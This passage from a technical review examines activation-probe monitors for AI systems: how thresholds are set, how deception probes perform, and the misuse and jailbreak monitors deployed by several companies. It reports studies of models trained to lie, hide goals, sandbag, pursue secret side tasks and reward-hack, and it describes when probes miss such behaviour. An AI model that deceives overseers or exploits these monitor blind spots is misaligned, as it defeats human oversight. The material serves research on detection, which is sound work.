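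Suppose 200 of 10,000 harmless scores are above t = 3 and σ = 0.5. The table shows how much the threshold for a 0.01% rate depends on the shape, and what happens if the operator assumes a shape of zero.

| True shape ξ | Correct threshold for 0.01% | Actual rate at a threshold of 5.65 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.63 | 0% |
| 0 | 5.65 | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 7.71 | 0.054% |

If the tail of the harmless scores is heavier than assumed, false alarms are five times as frequent as intended. If it is lighter, the threshold is higher than any harmless score, and the monitor misses target cases that a lower threshold would catch without adding false alarms.

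The shape is hard to estimate. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives its standard error as about (1 + ξ)/√N, or 0.07 with 200 scores above t. Zhou fitted tails to the toxicity scores of texts written by language models. In a pilot with 2,000 texts per condition, and therefore 100 scores above t, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the shape from 0.69 to 0.97. The pilot passed a standard test of fit, but with 30,000 texts the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916.

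Even the larger estimates were misleading, because the toxicity scores were probabilities, which can't exceed 1. For one model, 14% of the scores above the 99th percentile were bunched between 0.9 and 1. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, the shapes at the 99th percentile were between −0.18 and 0, and all four models passed the test of fit. A developer using a logistic probe should therefore fit the tail to the raw score w·h + b, which is already in log-odds. Zhou also recommends moving the starting level up and down by two percentiles and distrusting the result if the shape changes by 0.05 or more.

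A more basic assumption is that the tail follows the same pattern beyond the sample as within it. Suppose 1 in 20,000 harmless conversations comes from a specialist, such as a virologist, whose questions score around 8. A sample of 10,000 has a 61% chance of containing no such conversation, in which case no statistical check on the sample could reveal the problem. With a shape of zero, the fit would then put the threshold for a 0.001% rate at 6.8, and the specialists would raise the actual rate to about 0.006%.

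The method also assumes that scores are independent and that their distribution stays the same over time. Siffer and colleagues confirmed that their thresholds approach the correct value on simulated bell-curve data with a target rate of 0.1%. They then used the method to detect attacks in network traffic, with a target of 0.01% per 50-millisecond window. Their alarms caught 86% of attack connections but also flagged almost 4% of harmless ones. These rates are not directly comparable with the target, which applies to windows rather than connections, but an operator who expected about 0.01% of harmless connections to trigger an alarm would have greatly underestimated the number of false alarms.

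Other work on monitoring is similarly cautious about extrapolated thresholds. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that the method can in principle reach rates below 1/n, where n is the sample size, but tests it only at 1% and 0.1%. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) assumes that tails are not heavy, because a heavy tail could require a threshold too extreme to be useful. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) calls the result a fitted operating point rather than a guarantee. Gao doesn't extrapolate and has the monitor abstain when the sample is too small.

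An extrapolated threshold is most useful as a provisional setting while the operator collects more harmless traffic. Confirming the threshold takes as much data as setting it by the ranking rule would have. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is no higher than 0.01%, the operator needs 29,956 new, independent harmless conversations with no alarms.

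## What research probes detect at low false-positive rates

A threshold rule can keep false alarms within a limit, but it doesn't determine how many target cases score above the threshold. At strict thresholds, researchers have reported detection rates from zero to more than 95%. This spread comes partly from the probes and partly from how researchers chose the threshold, which harmless texts they used, and what they counted as one case.

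### An early deception probe

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model to recognize deceptive replies. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the method. The training replies are simple true and false statements of fact. Each appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. A logistic regression learns to use the activations on the reply to predict which instruction came before it.

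The reply has the same wording in both versions, and the probe is fitted without its last five tokens, where the statement usually turns out to be true or false. The probe therefore has to rely on what the instruction changed inside the model. Natarajan and colleagues rescaled each activation entry to a standard deviation of one in their own version of the probe, and found a ridge penalty of strength 1 worked best.

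Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 in tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations. It caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate, measured on replies to ordinary instructions. Those replies are easier to tell from deception than honest replies in the test scenarios would be.

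In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found that the released code did not set the threshold as published. The published method averages the token scores of each harmless reply and sets the threshold so that 1% of these averages exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the harmless replies and took the 99th percentile of their scores. After they corrected this, detection on the role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

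The direction of the change is surprising because averages vary less than single tokens, so the correction should have lowered the threshold and increased detections. One possible explanation is that a few short harmless replies had high averages. Short replies add only a few tokens to a pool, but they count as much as long ones when each reply is counted once.

### Wider tests of deception probes

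Natarajan and colleagues tested a probe built from the original pair of instructions on ten datasets of replies from Gemma 2 9B, and the mean AUROC was only 0.689. On one dataset, in which the model is pressured to deny facts it knows, the AUROC was 0.374. The probe scored honest replies above deceptive ones more often than not, and lowering the threshold could not have corrected that ranking.

They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. The best single pair of instructions raised the mean AUROC to 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that choice relied on the test results, so 0.797 is an upper limit.

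Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore separated honest from deceptive replies in nearly every dataset, but along directions that probes trained on the standard pairs did not find. Some of that separation may come from accidental differences between the honest and deceptive halves of a dataset. A probe trained on bare factual statements can also perform poorly on chats, according to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026).

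Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 probe for 31 models and tested it on lies that a prompt had asked for. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.84. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest replies that raise no alarm, so

detection rate − false-positive rate = 2 · balanced accuracy − 1

A balanced accuracy of 0.84 means the detection rate was 68 percentage points above the false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to have a hidden behavior and deny it when asked. The probe's median balanced accuracy on these models was 0.52, a difference of only 4 points. Its AUROC was 0.75, so applying a threshold set on ordinary chat discarded some of the information in the scores.

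A probe that reads the model's answer to the follow-up question "Did you lie in the last message?" performed better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65. A language model that judged the written reasoning scored 0.82. This comparison favors the judge because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

The main change since then is larger and more varied training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks, most of which combine existing datasets with questions about whether the model told the truth. Some probes combine information from many layers and tokens. To monitor an agent, the system asks after each step whether the agent did anything the user didn't request, then compares the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

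On SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents secretly pursue a side task, the best AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. The gap was much larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate on the largest Qwen model, one type of probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the target steps than a text monitor using the language model Kimi K3. Performance was still improving with more training data when the full training set was used.

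Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained, plus one of their own. The AUROC was at least 0.90 for five of the eight. Simply comparing the model's own probabilities for the two answers did about as well as the most flexible probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

These results don't yet establish a reliable alarm. In the agent tests, the study set the 1% threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on harmless steps, so the false-positive rate on those same steps was fixed in advance and not tested on new traffic. The rate is also per step, so if errors were independent, about 39% of harmless 50-step tasks would trigger at least one false alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues themselves say that false positives may be a challenge in realistic use.

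In *AgentDecept*, Zhang and colleagues also measured the false-positive rate per turn. They caught all 37 deceptive runs at a rate of 5%, but runs averaged 16 turns. If errors were independent, that threshold would flag about 56% of honest 16-turn runs.

Zhang and colleagues also widened the target by combining the probe for false statements with probes for concealment and evasive wording, and raising an alarm when any of the three crossed its threshold. This added only two target runs, for a total of 39. Yet at 5% false positives per turn, the combined detector caught 29 runs, eight fewer than the single probe. Its threshold for false statements must have been stricter, presumably because the 5% limit applied to all three probes together.

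### Gao's audit of four settings

Gao fixed the thresholds before looking at test performance, using the ranking rule described earlier on separate harmless cases. This gave 95% confidence that the false-positive rate would not exceed 5% or 10%. The table gives the resulting rates. The "joint" monitors combine an activation probe with a predictor that uses only text or other visible information.

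| Setting and monitor | AUROC | False positives and detection, 5% limit | False positives and detection, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, joint | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
| Refusal prediction, joint | 0.935 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |
| Prompt injection, mean activation | 0.922 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 10.5% |
| Prompt injection, last-token activation | 0.803 | 0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
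| Browser tasks, last-token activation | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

The high-stakes inputs come from the benchmark by McKenzie and colleagues. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64% of them, at a false-positive rate less than a seventh of the 5% allowed. Gao had only 69 harmless cases for calibration, so the threshold had to be the highest score among them. With more harmless cases, the same monitor could have used a lower threshold and caught more. The activations were still useful, since the predictor based on words alone caught 38% at its own 5% threshold.

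In the refusal setting, the monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request before the model writes anything. Gao had 372 calibration cases for this setting, and a shortage of data explains less of the shortfall. Setting the threshold at an ordinary percentile, with no confidence requirement, would have raised the activation probe's detection at the 5% false-positive limit only from 72% to 75%. About a fifth of the test requests also appeared in the official training set. With those requests removed, the joint monitor still caught 71%, so memorized requests don't account for the result.

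Gao also tried a training objective for a refusal probe that rewards good ranking only where the false-positive rate is below 10%. It lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false positives fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer who chose between the two probes by AUROC would have picked the one that performed worse at that limit. The evidence for the method is weak, because Gao had already seen the test results and a version aimed at the 5% limit cut detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

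The prompt-injection setting uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text returned by a tool contains an attacker's instructions. The monitor reads the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent just after it receives this text and predicts whether the agent will carry out the attacker's goal. Gao ran each case up to ten times and kept the highest score from the safe attempts and the highest from the unsafe ones. The test had 75 cases with at least one safe attempt and 38 with at least one unsafe attempt, and many cases had both.

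The monitor that averaged activations over the whole request caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% limit and four at the 10% limit. Its AUROC of 0.922 is based on scores for single attempts, while these detection rates are based on the highest score in each case. The monitor that used the last token caught 20 of the 38 at the 10% limit, but it also flagged 14 of the 75 safe cases. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce that many false alarms less than 0.2% of the time. The text-based and joint monitors did no better, with false-positive rates of 20.0%, so the failure was not limited to activation monitors.

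In the fourth setting, Gao tried to predict when an agent would fail at web browser tasks. The ranking rule requires at least 29 independent harmless task templates for calibration, even for a 10% limit. Only 23 were available, so the monitor never raised an alarm.

The four settings are not a random sample, and Gao doesn't use them to estimate how often activation monitors fail. Gao ran the high-stakes and refusal analyses after seeing earlier results on those benchmarks. The other two settings used a single 7-billion-parameter model, and the prompt-injection test covered only one kind of attack and had 38 unsafe cases, short of the planned minimum of 40. Gao did not measure the burden false alarms place on reviewers, so the audit can't show whether any of these monitors would be worth running.

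### Four causes of a miss

The remedy for a missed case depends on why the monitor missed it.

| Cause | Typical sign | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Understated scores | The case ranks high but falls below a threshold in fixed units | A new threshold |
| Overlapping scores | Harmless cases score as high as the missed case, even on familiar data | A better probe or a second monitor |
| Shifted population | Error rates on new traffic differ from those in calibration | New calibration cases or retraining |
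| No signal | Even a probe trained on similar cases with correct labels cannot find them | A later reading or other evidence |

Uniform shrinkage can't explain the misses in Gao's audit by understating scores, because Gao calculated the thresholds from the probes' own scores. A ridge penalty could still have ranked a rare kind of attack lower, which would appear as overlap between attack and benign scores. To find out, a developer would have to compare detection of that kind of attack at several penalty strengths.

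Overlap between harmless and target scores is the most likely explanation for most of the missed refusals, since more than a quarter of them fell below the threshold even with plenty of calibration data. The effect of overlap on detection depends on where it occurs. If harmless and target scores followed bell curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.92 would correspond to a detection rate of about 64% at 5% false positives. The averaged monitor on AgentDojo detected nothing at its 5% threshold, which was the second-highest of 100 harmless case scores. A handful of high-scoring harmless cases can push a threshold above the target scores while barely affecting AUROC.

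That monitor also raised no false alarms among the 75 safe cases at the 10% limit, when about four were expected. Its scores may therefore have been lower throughout the test than in calibration, which would be a shift in population. The evidence is weak, because a count of zero would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The last-token monitor shows a clearer shift in the opposite direction, since it raised false alarms at almost twice the intended rate.

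A shift can also change what the probe's direction measures. Cooney and colleagues tested two probes on models that pretended not to know the user's gender. The rebuilt 2025 probe was at chance even when a prompt, not training, produced the behavior, so it had never been able to detect this kind of lie. The follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in the prompted version but did much worse after training, because it lost its signal when training changed the model.

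### When there may be nothing to read

A deception probe is meant to detect a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it says. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) asked what happens when there is no such conflict. He trained two models to respond with hostility to questions on one harmless topic. The "Liar" learned only to be hostile, while the "Fanatic" also learned to reason that hostility protected the user. Both gave hostile answers to about 95% or more of the target questions. Haralambiev reports that probes detected the Liar more than 95% of the time and the Fanatic almost never.

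The false-positive rates make this contrast less clear. Depending on the layers, one probe tested on Mistral 7B flagged the Liar in 96% to 100% of cases, the Fanatic in 21% to 67%, and the original, harmless model in 33% to 83%. As Haralambiev argues, the probe did not distinguish the Fanatic from a harmless model, but at that threshold it would also have raised too many false alarms to be useful for detecting the Liar.

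Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as hard to predict as a cryptographic random function. The proof's application to activations is doubtful. An outsider can't predict such a function without its secret key, but a model that acts on the trigger has the key in its weights and must compute the function's output somewhere, so a probe might be able to read it. A single topic of conversation is also a far simpler trigger than such a function.

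Hollinsworth and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model they trained to promote a fictional company to business customers and to deny doing so. Their probe caught 94% of these denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. A safety check using the free-customer prompt would have missed the hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting. If so, the denial is not a lie, and the probe was right not to flag it.

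Warning of an unsafe action before it happens is harder still, because a probe may detect the situation a model is in without predicting what the model will do. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested a direction that distinguished a fine-tuned model from its original version with an AUROC of 1.000. The score did not cross its threshold in any of 342 cases in which the model continued an unsafe course of action, so it gave no warning of what the model was about to do.

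In another test, their probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified prompts by subject area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for future behavior reached only 0.801 and was 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Training in one subject area and testing in another gave no benefit in five of six combinations.

Part of the outcome may depend on random choices the model makes after the probe reading, which no score can predict. Gao's agents generated text partly at random, and 31 of the 82 AgentDojo cases had both safe and unsafe attempts, though the attempts could differ before the reading as well as after it.

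Much of the information a monitor gets from activations is also present in the text. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors trained to predict whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. The monitors were small sets of added weights with access to the model's stored computations, so they were more flexible than linear probes. Some used the original run, while others used a new run on a paraphrased, reformatted or otherwise altered transcript. Access to the original run raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative.

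The benefit was larger for examples where paraphrasing the input changed the model's behavior. In the business-customer experiment, the probe responded differently to the same denial in two settings, which also shows that activations can sometimes contain information that the text does not. A developer can test for this advantage by running a text-based monitor on the same transcripts and comparing it with the probe at the same false-positive rate.

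### Graded emotional states

The probes above are used for yes-or-no classification, while emotion vectors are meant to measure how strongly a model represents an emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onward. An emotion's vector is its average activation minus the average across all the emotions, and its score is the projection of a new activation onto this vector.

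A further step removes the directions in which activations on emotionally neutral text vary most, enough to account for half of their variance. This is almost the reverse of a ridge penalty, which preserves high-variance directions and shrinks the others. The method uses no regression or penalty, so ridge shrinkage can't occur. But the scores have no natural unit, and a score twice as high need not mean an emotion twice as intense.

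To check that the emotion scores track degree, Sofroniew and colleagues varied numbers in otherwise identical prompts, such as the dose of a painkiller that a user reports taking. The scores changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. They also ranked 64 activities by how often the model chose each over the others. The "blissful" score correlated with this preference measure at 0.71, and the "hostile" score at −0.74. These correlations cover the full range of activities, not the extremes specifically.

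*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared probes with models' ratings of their own states in eight models of up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers built each probe from replies written under two opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad. To get the probe's direction, they took the difference between the two average activations, divided each entry by its variance within the two groups, and scaled the result to a length of one. This method has no ridge penalty, and the scale is again arbitrary.

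Each model was asked for a rating from 0 to 9 after every turn in 100 conversations. The recorded rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, rather than a single answer. This averaging pulls ratings away from the ends of the scale. A model that assigns 60% to a 9 and 40% to a 6 gets a rating of 7.8, and only near-certainty produces a rating close to 9.

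Probe scores taken before the question explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in ratings, even when counting only the combinations of model and emotion with a significant positive link. Scores taken at the start of the model's answer explained 13.6%. The question shifted probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as much. Asking a model how it feels therefore changes the state that the operator is trying to measure.

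Neither study measures error at the extremes, which would require an independent scale of the state's true intensity. A model's own rating is only another imperfect measure. The earlier formula does show how severely such a probe could understate high ratings if a developer used it to predict them. With an R² of 0.136, conversations rated 3 points above average would have predictions averaging only 0.4 points above it. With the scores from before the question, those predictions would average only 0.06 points above it.

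## What deployed probe monitors show

At a false-positive rate of 1%, which is common in research, a service that handles a million queries a day would get about 10,000 false alarms daily. Companies that run probes on real traffic therefore need much lower rates, or a more expensive model that checks the probe's alarms before anything happens to the user. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI each published a detailed account of such a monitor in 2026, all designed to detect misuse by users. Of the rates below, only Anthropic's include measurements on live traffic.

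### Anthropic's two-stage monitor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a monitor that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing. When the score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange too. Each of the two gives a score in log-odds, and the monitor combines them:

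final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

If the final score is too high, the monitor blocks the rest of the response.

The probe joins the activations from all layers into one long vector and scores each token. During training, it averages these scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single stray token does not count as harm. In use, it replaces this window with a moving average, which only requires storing one number.

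The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score text as it arrives. Suppose two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one of them turns harmful later. If every token counts equally, the loss on the opening is lowest when the probe gives it a probability of 0.5, even though it contains nothing harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the loss at each token a weight of

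exp(score/τ) / Σ exp(score/τ)

with τ = 1. If the opening scores −4 and the harmful passage scores 4, a token in the opening has about 1/3,000 of the weight of a token in the passage. The probe can then score the opening low at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, the highest-scoring tokens also get the most weight, so training heavily penalizes confident false alarms. The paper does not mention a ridge penalty or weight decay in its description of the probe's training.

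The team tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get harmful answers from a model. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best. With both techniques and all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and probes that used fewer layers did worse. The full probe almost matched the fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

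Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two language-model classifiers. The probe's and classifier's rankings of attacks were less similar than those of the two language-model classifiers, so each could make up for some of the other's mistakes. The gain may be slightly overstated because the team used the test data to choose the weights for each combination.

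From December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the two-stage monitor in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the monitor would have refused 0.05%, so fewer than 1 in 100 escalations would have led to a refusal. False alarms would have affected at most 0.05% of queries, since some of the queries marked for refusal may have been harmful. The deployment can't show how many harmful queries the monitor missed, because nobody had labelled the traffic.

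Evidence about misses comes from people Anthropic invited to attack the monitor. The table compares the monitor with three systems that have no probe. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
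| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads input and output together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The probe saves a lot of compute, but whether it makes the system more robust is uncertain. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe. If that system's true vulnerability rate were the same as that of the cascade without a probe, and vulnerabilities turned up at random, attackers would have found one or none about 48% of the time.

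The probe did not reduce refusals either. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for an earlier published system. Their own implementation of that earlier design, in the first row of the table, refused 0.073% of traffic, and the two middle systems refused less than the one with the probe.

The team calibrated the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public dataset, but the systems refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. A threshold set on production traffic could have been lower and still met the 0.1% limit, and it might have stopped more attacks.

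Anthropic's earlier work on reusing activations had already favored a probe as the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe using a moving average performed between two separate classifiers that used about 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest classifier. Using the moving-average probe as a filter reduced the largest classifier's compute more than tenfold, with little loss in performance. They warned that an attacker who can fool the first stage never faces the second. The attacks in that study were aimed at other classifiers, so the later tests, in which people attacked the complete monitor directly, are stronger evidence.

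### Google's probes for long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes use activations from one layer near the middle of the model. The researchers trained them to minimize cross-entropy with AdamW, an optimizer with built-in weight decay, and saw little or no overfitting over 1,000 passes through the data.

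Prompts to Gemini can contain about a million tokens, but the team trained most of the probes only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts as well cost 22 times as much, so the team looked for pooling rules that would work on long prompts without such training. The table shows how some of the monitors performed on test prompts.

| Monitor | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
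|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, rolling means | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
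| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The results fit the earlier arithmetic on averages and maxima. Kramár and colleagues selected the attention probe with rolling means over 10-token windows, which nearly matched the probe trained on long prompts.

The selected probe did worse on other kinds of traffic. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that another language model had rewritten to disguise them. It also flagged 6.7% of short, harmless questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about it.

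The team chose each threshold on validation data, giving false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. This need not mean that a false alarm is worse than a miss, because the weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks. If the expected cost of errors is

(1 − π) · F · (cost of a false alarm) + π · (1 − D) · (cost of a miss)

with a base rate π, false-positive rate F and detection rate D, then a tenfold weight on F at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 implies that a miss is about 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm.

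The validation data contained only short prompts, so the same threshold may not suit long ones. The ordinary attention probe missed 87.9% of long attacks but raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts. A lower threshold for long prompts might have caught some of the missed attacks, but these figures aren't enough to tell how many. The threshold for the version that took the maximum was much too low on long prompts.

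Google's cascade has two thresholds on the probe's score. It treats prompts below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as attacks, and sends the rest to a language model for classification. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, one such cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. In another comparison, sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash for everything. The uncertainty ranges of most settings overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

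According to Kramár and colleagues, when a probe's score crosses the threshold, the service can apply a misuse mitigation instead of continuing its answer. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic as having deployed cascades that start with a probe. But the error rates in the table come from test sets, some of them synthetic, so they don't show how often Google's live probes raise alarms or miss attacks. Kramár and colleagues also caution that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

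### Reflection AI's probe for agents

During a long task, an agent can receive a harmful request, refuse it, and later help with something harmful. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which was designed to locate each of these moments. It monitors Beam-501B-A23B, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 weights. It updates a memory of 128 numbers at each token, so a score can reflect earlier messages as well as the current token.

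A language model divided the training conversations into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and labelled more than a million of them as harmful or harmless. Training used a version of Anthropic's softmax-weighted loss within each chunk, with a temperature of 0.1, which puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring tokens. The weight decay was 0.01.

Alfano and colleagues compared probes that differed only in whether they were trained on chunk labels or on a single label per conversation. They measured the area under the curve up to a false-positive rate of 10%, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1. The probe trained on chunk labels was clearly better at finding harmful requests, scoring 0.90 against 0.64. It was slightly worse at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, scoring 0.947 against 0.958.

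The probe has one threshold for user requests and another for the model's assistance, because harmless chunks of the two types have different score distributions. It flags a conversation if any chunk crosses the threshold for its type. Alfano and colleagues first set each threshold for a fixed false-positive rate per chunk, then moved both by the same amount until the probe flagged at most 1% or 5% of the harmless validation conversations.

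The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set at the 5% setting and 65.0% at the 1% setting. The next table gives the results for whole conversations by source.

| Source of conversations | Harmful ones detected, 1% and 5% settings | Harmless ones flagged, 1% and 5% settings |
|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 80.2%, 94.1% | 0.98%, 5.44% |
| Recorded deployment data | 72.7%, 92.5% | 1.32%, 6.93% |
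| Synthetic conversations | 92.1%, 97.8% | 0.21%, 2.48% |
| Gray Swan, a red-teaming company | 77.0%, 89.8% | 1.75%, 19.30% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 93.2%, 98.1% | 3.61%, 9.64% |
| SWE-chat, ordinary coding sessions | none included | 0.09%, 0.56% |

The same thresholds flagged harmless conversations at almost ten times the rate in the full test set as in ordinary coding sessions. The test set deliberately includes harmless work that resembles misuse. For a service used mostly for coding, the 0.56% rate from ordinary coding sessions may be more realistic, but it is based on only 18 flagged sessions out of 3,217. The Gray Swan figure of 19.30% is even less certain, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points.

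At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 10.83% of harmless chunks but only 5.44% of harmless conversations, although a single flagged chunk is enough to flag a conversation. Most of those chunks came from conversations that also contained harm, where the probe flagged 21.0% of harmless chunks, compared with 0.80% in entirely harmless conversations. When Alfano and colleagues inspected the flagged chunks, many seemed to contain harm that the labelling model had missed.

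The labelling may also make the task look easier than it is, because the test excludes chunks that the labelling model left unlabelled when it could not classify them clearly. Real traffic will contain such chunks, and a monitor has to score them.

Much of the probe's advantage over text monitors lies in locating harm within a conversation, so the comparison depends on whether the operator needs to do that. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model prompted to score each chunk, detected 72.7% of harmful chunks at the 5% setting, about 20 percentage points fewer than the probe. For whole conversations the difference almost disappeared, with Kimi K3 detecting 92.6% and the probe 94.1%.

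The probe's first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 279 of 2,828 harmful conversations, within it in 1,586, and after it in 795 (28%). The other 168 had no alarm. Reflection AI intends an alarm to let the system steer the model toward a safe answer. If the model then refuses or gives harmless help, the score should fall below the threshold and the response can continue.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that Gray Swan's automated attacker had made on Beam. Of those attempts, 8.27% had succeeded, but only 0.56% would have succeeded if the probe had blocked every attempt it flagged by the end of the response. For 16 of the 88 harmful goals, at least one successful attack went unflagged. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe and had not tried to evade it, so this is weaker evidence than Anthropic's direct tests.

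All of these detection rates come from offline tests, but Reflection AI did measure how much the probe slowed the model inside the software that serves Beam. With 64 simultaneous users, the model's output slowed by 4.8% when the probe shared a processor with the model, and by 0.6% when the probe had an extra processor of its own.

### Probes for misuse and misbehavior at other companies

Lubana and colleagues at the research company Goodfire published another account of misuse probes, *Training and deploying production cyber monitors on Kimi K3*, in October 2026. Makelov and colleagues at OpenAI followed in November with *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment*. According to Alfano and colleagues, OpenAI's classifier passes each activation through a small neural network and combines tokens by attention with a decay, using one label per turn. They add that Goodfire built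 its monitor into the software that serves the model, as Reflection AI did, but did not release that software openly.

Companies also use probes to watch for misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that monitors the company's internal traffic for misaligned models and unauthorized actions by agents. Activation probes form the first layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human responders. The system extends the two-stage cascade, with more resource-intensive analysis at each later layer.

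Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task by exploiting how it is graded. Goodfire trained probes to detect this signal in real time. Detecting reward hacking is closer to monitoring a model's internal state than detecting misuse is, but it is still a yes/no task, so it doesn't test whether a probe would understate an unusually strong state.

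### How these designs handle shrinkage

In the published tests, Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI all set each monitor's threshold from that monitor's own scores, so uniform shrinkage would not have changed which inputs triggered alarms.

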